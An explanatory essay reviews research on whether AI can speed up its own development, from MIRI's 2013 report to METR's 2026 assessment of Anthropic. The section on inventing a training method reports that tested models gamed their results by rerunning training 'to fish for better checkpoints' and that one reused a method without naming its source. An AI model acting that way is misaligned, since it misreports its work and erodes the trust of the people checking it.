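| He had an opinion, but a formal argument would help | Is human intelligence the limit? Does Good's argument hold? Would one project pull ahead, or would the whole economy advance together? |
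| Useful, but good data seemed unlikely | How much time is left? How much are smarter researchers worth compared with a thousand times the computing power? What are the warning signs? |

A finding that nobody can know the answer would also affect how people prepare. Suppose a takeoff could last anywhere from five minutes to ten years, with every tenfold range equally likely. The chance that it lasts within a factor of three of one month is then only about 16 percent. A plan that works only in that case would probably fail, so it makes sense to prepare for several outcomes.

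### The terms and the first readers

Yudkowsky guessed that the whole programme would take a doctoral thesis, or several researchers with serious funding. MIRI would pay only for work that offered enough hope of new answers to justify its cost. Applicants needed some mathematical economics and enough statistics to know how a model with too many adjustable parameters misleads. They also had to guard against bias, including bias toward neutral or uncertain conclusions. They didn't need to have read anything about intelligence explosions.

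MIRI set up a private mailing list for qualified researchers and planned to share its own results there first. The release notice, MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, directed everyone else to a public discussion page.

Many of the early comments on Yudkowsky's announcement were about the report's writing. One reader objected to learning on the first page how Good had anglicised his name. Another said that most of the report read like a blog post, which might confuse newcomers who expected a research paper. A third thought a competent technical writer could turn it into a paper or two within about a week.

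The reader who asked about units also wanted more computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The argument for a fizzle depends on claims about this growth, which the report states only in general terms. Others answered that evolution found useful proteins without solving the hardest cases of protein folding, so an AI might not need to solve them either. The request was still reasonable, since the report has only a few short formulas and mostly proposes that others supply the models.

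One reader proposed a cheap experiment in which teams of two, three and four rated chess players would play many games against individuals. This would give each team a rating and show how much stronger it was than its members. Another reader offered to find a partner and start playing online. Yudkowsky expected teams of up to five to do fairly well and the steep losses to come at a hundred people or more, so the experiment would have missed the range he cared about most.

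### Six kinds of algorithm

Katja Grace, who had helped with the research for the 2013 report, wrote the first substantial follow-up, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. MIRI commissioned the study to help answer the returns question. Hanson saw an early draft, apparently through the mailing list. Grace reasoned that if the smartest minds are software, they may improve as fast as their algorithms can, so the history of ordinary algorithms should give some idea of how fast that would be.

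| Area | Progress |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) | 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions |
| Chess and Go | About 50 Elo points a year in chess and one stone (a handicap unit) a year in Go |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year, with an unclear contribution from software |
| Physics simulations | About half from software |
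| Mixed integer programming (used in planning and scheduling) | Some programs doubled in speed each year on the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Percentage accuracy rose more and more slowly |

These results are the basis for the estimate that software gained 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. Grace warned that people tend to report on the algorithms that improve fastest. Satisfiability programs, for example, improved much faster on problems chosen afterwards than in competitions. Sherry and Thompson's broader survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), supports the warning. About half of the 113 families of algorithms it covered had improved little or not at all.

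The result for machine learning looks odd now because the field advanced very quickly soon afterward. Accuracy can't rise above 100 percent, so progress measured this way can seem to slow down when it is steady. Going from 80 to 90 percent halves the number of mistakes, and so does going from 90 to 95, but the second step adds only half as many points. Grace made a similar point about translation programs. AI Impacts wrote in a later note that the findings cover nothing after 2013 and that machine learning had since sped up.

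A more serious gap was the lack of data on research effort. Grace wanted to know how much improvement a year of one intelligent person's time produces, but for the most part could measure only the improvement. Even when one person writes a chess program, it is hard to tell how many hours they spend or how much they borrow from others. Without that information, the study can't give a value of *r*. For a program that doubles in speed every year, *r* is one if research effort also doubles every year, but about seven if effort grows by 10 percent a year.

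Grace suggested running old programs on modern hardware, which Hippke did for chess eight years later. The original figures also stayed in use. In her 2020 draft forecast of AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used a summary of those figures as one of two starting points for estimating how fast algorithms improve.

### MIRI turns to mathematics

Two weeks before Yudkowsky's report came out, MIRI (2013) announced that it was changing direction to concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", AI that improves itself while keeping humane goals. Forecasting and other "strategic research" would get a minority of the research budget. Few people could do strategic research well, and most of the existing analysis was not written up clearly enough for newcomers to learn from. Mathematics also attracted academics more easily. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of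 one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

Yudkowsky had called the returns question the first open problem in Friendly AI. In MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, classed the question as strategic research, the part of the programme that MIRI was cutting. He wrote that the report had "enabled" Grace's study, but that MIRI still had to commission the study. He thought MIRI should describe open questions for others to work on and stop running large strategic projects itself.

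He also expected progress to be slow. He wrote that it might take ten doctoral theses to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" about an important strategic question, which would move someone from 50 percent confidence to 67 percent. Yudkowsky had thought one thesis might be enough for all three steps.

MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (June 2014) said that MIRI would finish a few pending projects and then leave most strategic research to others, mainly the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. By the following March, MIRI had made this cut "as planned", according to its *2014 review* (2015). MIRI gave staff, money and academic interest as its reasons. It had not found the returns impossible to measure, and Muehlhauser wanted more researchers to work on such questions.

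### One part-time researcher

Grace and Paul Christiano had meanwhile founded AI Impacts in 2014 to research questions about the future of AI that could affect people's decisions (EA Forum's *AI Impacts*). A donation for this purpose paid for MIRI to move the site to a better platform, and MIRI also planned to contribute articles until its earmarked money ran out (Muehlhauser 2015, *An improved "AI Impacts" website*).

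Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported grants to the new organization of $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The Future of Life Institute's grant was less than 1 percent of the $6.5 million listed in its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. By July 2022, AI Impacts had received more than $700,000 from three later funders, including Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum.

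AI Impacts mostly collected evidence on narrow questions. To help predict whether growth would be smooth or jerky, one of its largest projects searched the history of dozens of technologies for sudden jumps. It found ten that were each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the jump in explosive power per kilogram that came with the first nuclear weapons. Such jumps are therefore possible but rare. However, none of the technologies improved itself, so the list provides little evidence about cognitive reinvestment.

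### Davidson's model of takeoff

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a full model of how AI feeds back into AI research in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model repeats the following steps over simulated time.

1. Companies buy chips to train AI, and researchers improve the software. Computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software gives "effective compute".
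2. The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do.
3. AI takes over those tasks throughout the economy, including in AI research and chip design. The tasks it can't do yet limit how much this helps.
4. Research speeds up, following the economists' equation, and success attracts more investment. Both increase effective compute for the next round.

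Davidson defines takeoff as the time from when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them. In his central case, doing all of them takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20 percent, or a little over 13 doublings. At one doubling every six months, that would take more than six and a half years. Feedback shortens this, and Davidson's median estimate was about three years. Epoch AI, a research group, built a website where readers can change the assumptions and rerun the model.

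The model provides much of what Yudkowsky had asked for. Anyone can calculate its predictions, see which assumptions matter most and argue about a particular number. But it treats intelligence mainly as the share of human tasks an AI can do. Once AI can do them all, further improvement counts as more labour, even if the new AI has ideas that no number of older ones would have had. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about Hanson's economy of copied workers. Eth and Davidson's later definition accounts for such gains by converting better software into an equivalent number of copies, but someone still has to estimate the conversion.

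Hominid evolution has at most a small role in these later models. Researchers now have records of AI itself, including budgets, staff and training runs, which are closer to what they want to predict than hominid skulls are. Evolution was used mainly to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra, for example, used the total computation in evolutionary history as one estimate of how much computing power it might take to train a transformative AI. Yudkowsky thought data could not answer the question Cotra was addressing, and he criticized the method in 2021.

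Epoch AI's researchers also began estimating research effort and improvement together in the same field, which Grace's study had not done. Forethought, where Davidson now works, uses such estimates to study whether AI could sustain its own progress. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses how far AI could improve, but much of the paper is about the consequences, such as new weapons and AI-enabled dictatorships. MIRI had wanted to know whether an explosion would happen, and by 2025 some of its successors thought one was likely enough to plan for.

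### How much of the plan did anyone carry out?

Researchers have completed much of the first step for some views. Hoffman turned Bostrom's rule into growth curves, and economists have equations for the claim that better software could sustain its own improvement. Given enough computing power for experiments, that claim requires an *r* above one, so a test could show it to be false.

Yudkowsky's own view has had less of this treatment. He believed that history rules out most regular growth curves that would not lead to an explosion, but nobody seems to have written out those curves and checked them against history. The hominid part of the argument would probably fail such a check, because the fossil record can't distinguish an *r* of 0.5 from an *r* of 1.

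The second step is about half done. In *Lessons learned from modeling AI takeoffs, and a call for collaboration*, Hoffman describes work on a framework that would treat rival models as special cases of one larger model. He also modeled an AI that can either earn money for hardware or improve its own algorithms. If intelligence depends equally on hardware and algorithms, the AI should always split its effort evenly between the two, whatever hardware costs, as long as the price stays fixed. Hoffman then limited the project to conceptual work, without empirical results, and looked for others to take it over.

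The economists' equation has since become the closest thing to a common format for the debate. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion can now often say they disagree about *r*, or about how well researchers can substitute for chips. But nobody appears to have made the large table showing what each assumption implies for the whole range of evidence, from hominid skulls to the AI program Eurisko, so people can still cite whichever case suits them.

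Nobody has carried out the third step. Davidson's model can sample many combinations of assumptions, but their ranges depend heavily on his judgement, and every combination uses the same basic equations. If AI improves in a way that those equations can't describe, sampling more values won't reveal it. Yudkowsky wanted a range of curves wide enough to avoid this mistake. A wider range would also make the answer less certain, and it would probably have been "Dunno" with the evidence available in 2013.

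He doubted that anyone would get good data on how the value of smarter researchers compares with that of a thousand times the computing power. Later researchers have found some in laboratories' spending records, though so far it supports two opposite answers.

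## What do measurements of AI research show now?

To estimate *r* for AI software, researchers need to know how fast the software has improved and how much research went into it. They have measured the improvement fairly carefully. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 test results from language models built between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier estimated a halving time of nine months for image-recognition programs, with a wider interval of 4 to 25 months.

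Research effort is harder to measure. Counts of published papers miss the work that companies keep secret, staff lists include people who build products, and budgets include the cost of chips. If effort and software have both grown steadily for a long time, *r* is the doubling time of effort divided by the doubling time of software. The table shows how much *r* varies across the interval for language models.

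| Time for research effort to double | *r* if software doubles every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.86 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

Even this range may be too narrow, because growth in AI has not been steady for long. For Stockfish, the same shortcut gave an *r* of 2.4, while the full equation gave 0.82. Epoch AI's researchers also fitted the full equation to image recognition and got about 1.4, with a large margin of error.

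That estimate needs correcting in both directions before it applies to an AI that does its own research. It counts only savings in computing power, but better software also makes models more capable, and including that should raise *r*. Laboratories also bought far more chips for experiments over the same years, and accounting for the progress due to those chips should lower *r*. Any progress that came from scaling up a few inventions, such as the transformer, would lower it further if hardware is fixed.

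Forethought nevertheless concluded in 2025 that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up that year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r*, with a median of 1.2. The median is only slightly above one, which means little with a range that wide. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, who have worked on such estimates, have since written that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realize.

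### One estimate worked through

Davidson and Houlden also had to guess how much faster software would improve once AI had taken over all the research. Their range was 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. An eightfold speed-up turns a doubling every eight months into a doubling every month. If λ = 1, each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. At an *r* of 1.2 that factor is 0.89, so the second doubling takes about 27 days and the third about 24.

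| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 2.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 months |
| 0.82 (the chess estimate) | 1.16 times | 22 months |
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | about 1,500 years |

Ten software doublings would take 80 months at the present pace. With an *r* of 1.2 they would take about half a year, and even with the chess estimate, which counts as a fizzle, they would take less than two years. With an *r* of 0.4, the software would still double three times in the first year, twice as many times as it does now, before progress nearly stopped.

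These results depend at least as much on the initial speed-up as on *r*. If AI only doubled the pace at the start, ten doublings at the chess value would take 87 months, slightly longer than they take today. With the same start and an *r* of 1.2, they would take about two years.

In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls as software approaches its limits, which they put 6 to 16 powers of ten away. Training runs had recently gained about a factor of ten a year from chips and software together, so this leaves room for 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. They ran the model with many combinations of values and estimated a chance of about 60 percent that an AI research workforce would make more than three years of such progress in less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would make more than ten.

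The process these arguments describe starts when AI can do all of AI research. AI cannot do that yet, and the recent evidence is mostly about how close it is.

### Automated, faster, self-sustaining

Suppose researchers at a laboratory spend half their time writing code, and AI learns to write all of it instantly. The share of work automated is one half. Research speeds up by at most a factor of two, because the other half takes as long as before. The speedup is smaller if the researchers have to wait for chips. The return is a separate quantity that depends on how much the resulting models speed up the next round of research.

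People easily take evidence for one of these as evidence for the next. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that nearly everyone he meets at the leading laboratories now codes entirely through AI, and that the model Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench, about as high as the flaws in the test allow. He concludes that AI has automated "a major component" of AI research and speeds up everyone who works on it. The coding evidence supports the claim about automation well, but it provides much less information about the size of the speedup and none about returns.

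Epoch AI has tried to improve estimates of how much AI research is automated by listing more than sixty research tasks, each with a score from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and averaging them would hide the tasks that matter most. If AI does fifty-nine of sixty tasks and people do the last one slowly, that task limits how fast the research can go.

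### What OpenAI's agents can finish

The most detailed figures on automation come from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, people had put in more hours than agents.

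Fewer researchers were asking for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for troubleshooting experiments. One team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. But planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they finished successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

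OpenAI's second report of that name followed on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed, without human help, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The differences between kinds of work were larger than these gains. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing code for running and serving models. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe the same unevenness at Google DeepMind, in models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published comparable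 figures for its own research.

Doubling an agent's success rate doesn't necessarily double the speed of research, because the speedup also depends on how long supervision takes. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At a 23 percent success rate, the average time is 0.5 + 0.77 × 3, or 2.8 hours, so the agent barely helps. At 46 percent, it is 2.1 hours, and the researcher gets through these tasks 1.4 times as fast as without the agent. If supervision took an hour and a half instead, the average at 46 percent would be 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent.

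OpenAI cautioned that researchers may also be handing over different tasks than they did in March, so the figures don't isolate the models' ability. This could raise the success rate, because researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, or lower it, because researchers also get more ambitious and assign harder tasks.

Spending is an even weaker measure of progress. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Part of that increase may reflect a switch to more expensive models, and it does not show that OpenAI's research sped up by 62 percent in a month. OpenAI wrote in September that the overall pace of research would probably rise more slowly than such figures, because the least automated tasks and the supply of computing power would limit it.

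### Inventing a training method

For most of the tasks that OpenAI counts, a person has already decided what is worth doing. Asking a model for a discovery is a better test of the whole loop. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt at this. Epoch AI chose a recent training method called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had finished training too early to have read about it. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access, and instructions to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

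Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for that and for gains from outside the rules. The remaining improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Eurisko's rule H59 similarly got itself credited with other rules' discoveries. A person therefore has to check everything the models do, which uses up some of the time they save.

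Newer models had probably read the SDPO paper, which should have made the task far easier. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning its source. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle.

Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result with a different method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from other people's unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both.

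A sceptic can take these studies to mean that agents have automated only the research tasks that a computer can score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter critical of claims about imminent superintelligence, argues that benchmarks favour such tasks and that much of AI research isn't like them. Someone more confident about automation can point to the trend. Owen and Bye write that AI is far from automating AI research, but that recent models do far better than models would have done a year earlier.

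The evidence is too limited to choose between them. It covers one training method and two research questions, and most human researchers given 3,000 processor-hours and no colleagues would also fail to match a good recent paper. A study that gave human researchers the same budget would help a great deal. The 15 percent figure also doesn't measure the share of research automated, because nobody uses a method that achieves 15 percent of the gain of a better one.

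### Is the research going faster?

People who use AI have a poor record of estimating how much it speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks on their own projects with AI and some without. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster.

That trial is out of date, and METR has found it hard to repeat. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that 30 to 50 percent of the developers in a later study held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some of the most enthusiastic developers wouldn't take part. As AI gets more useful, the people and tasks that benefit most drop out of the experiment, so METR considers its newer estimate of the benefit a likely lower bound.

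METR's survey of AI users (2026) describes surveys as useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to assess the risk from automated research. In its review that May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR also criticized Anthropic's argument for overlooking how much research could speed up before AI had automated all of it.

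Counting code can overstate how much more research gets done. If half of a researcher's job isn't coding, then even if AI made coding instant, they should only finish twice as many projects, so a much larger rise in code needs explaining. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa considers several possible reasons. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, researchers may ask for code that is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as what they used to write, or they may just enjoy producing it. A commenter on Kwa's post described the same thing in product development, where a team could test more ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

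Kwa still thinks that Anthropic's researchers may well be more than twice as productive. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement that its research as a whole had sped up by well under a factor of two, because researchers also need chips. He guesses that research would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. If the pace is proportional to some power of their productivity, that power is about 0.55, close to a square root. (Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.)

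The same rule gives a rough figure for OpenAI. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher there said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If 60 percent of a team does as well with agents as the whole team does without them, agents multiply the team's effective size by 1.67, and 1.67 to the power of 0.55 is about 1.3. Nobody had to give up any colleagues, so this figure is only as reliable as any other survey answer.

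### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure progress itself. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people there, and examined internal data on models, computing power and staff. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

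Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models are included, the estimate falls to 1.4.

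METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI makes the research about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. METR is confident that faster growth in training runs didn't cause the acceleration, but suspects that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

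There are several reasons to be careful with the figure. The earlier period may have been unusually slow. The best models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. Index points, like Elo points, have no natural size. Epoch AI has also pointed out that a company can appear to progress faster just by releasing models more often, unless the analyst corrects for this.

Totals across companies can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. This acceleration did not require either OpenAI's or Anthropic's growth rate to rise. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

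Anthropic's own estimate is close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, that the company admitted the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of that July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

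Lorica (2026) argues in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the central finding is significant despite its limits, because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. A sceptic would stress that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life". People with very good tools can work 1.7 times as fast even if the tools can't work without them, so these two readings of METR's findings are compatible.

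The measurements may soon become less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### What a doubled pace implies about *r*

A doubled pace of progress is compatible with any value of *r*. Take the economists' equation with λ = 1, and suppose that research effort has doubled every year for a long time and produced steady progress. AI then doubles the effort once, on top of its usual growth, and gives no further boost. Progress immediately goes twice as fast, but it also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the pace falls to 1.33 times the old one after a year and 1.14 times after two. These figures are the same whether *r* is 0.4 or 3.6.

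The pace can stay at double or above only if AI's contribution keeps growing. The strength of the feedback loop therefore depends on how much each new generation of models adds to the speedup. The loop is weak if AI makes Anthropic's research 1.7 times as fast now and 1.8 times as fast after another large gain in ability, but strong if the same gain raises the speedup to 3. METR's assessment provides one data point, and estimating a return takes at least two that are measured in comparable ways. Comparable measurements are hard to get because models keep reaching the limits of what the benchmarks can measure.

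One body of public evidence comes closer to measuring *r*. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected the history of seven problems in which people try to make an algorithm more efficient or improve a score. One is Stockfish. Two others are contests to train a small neural network to a set standard as fast as possible, and language models have contributed to recent records in both. METR found no clear change of slope in any of the seven, but it did find clear changes in how fast people discover software security flaws and new mathematical results.

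This surprised METR, because other researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known result on all five optimization problems they tried. One possible explanation is that flaws and theorems come in large backlogs, so an AI can find thousands that nobody had got round to, and finding one doesn't make the next much harder. An efficient algorithm, by contrast, is a single object that people improve repeatedly, and each improvement leaves less to find. If so, the seven series are the better guide to cognitive reinvestment, because an AI improving its own software is also working repeatedly on one object.

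A more confident reader can answer that hardly anyone is spending much money on these contests. Companies use their agents on their own models and keep the results secret, so public records could stay flat while private ones improve. Some of the seven are also old problems that may have little room left for improvement. Both replies are plausible, but they imply that the relevant data are somewhere else.

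Ho and Whitfill think experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. Some of the missing data already exist but have not been published. Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not publish included estimates of algorithmic progress, which are half of what is needed to calculate *r*. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has renewed its proposal that AI companies publish indicators of self-improvement.
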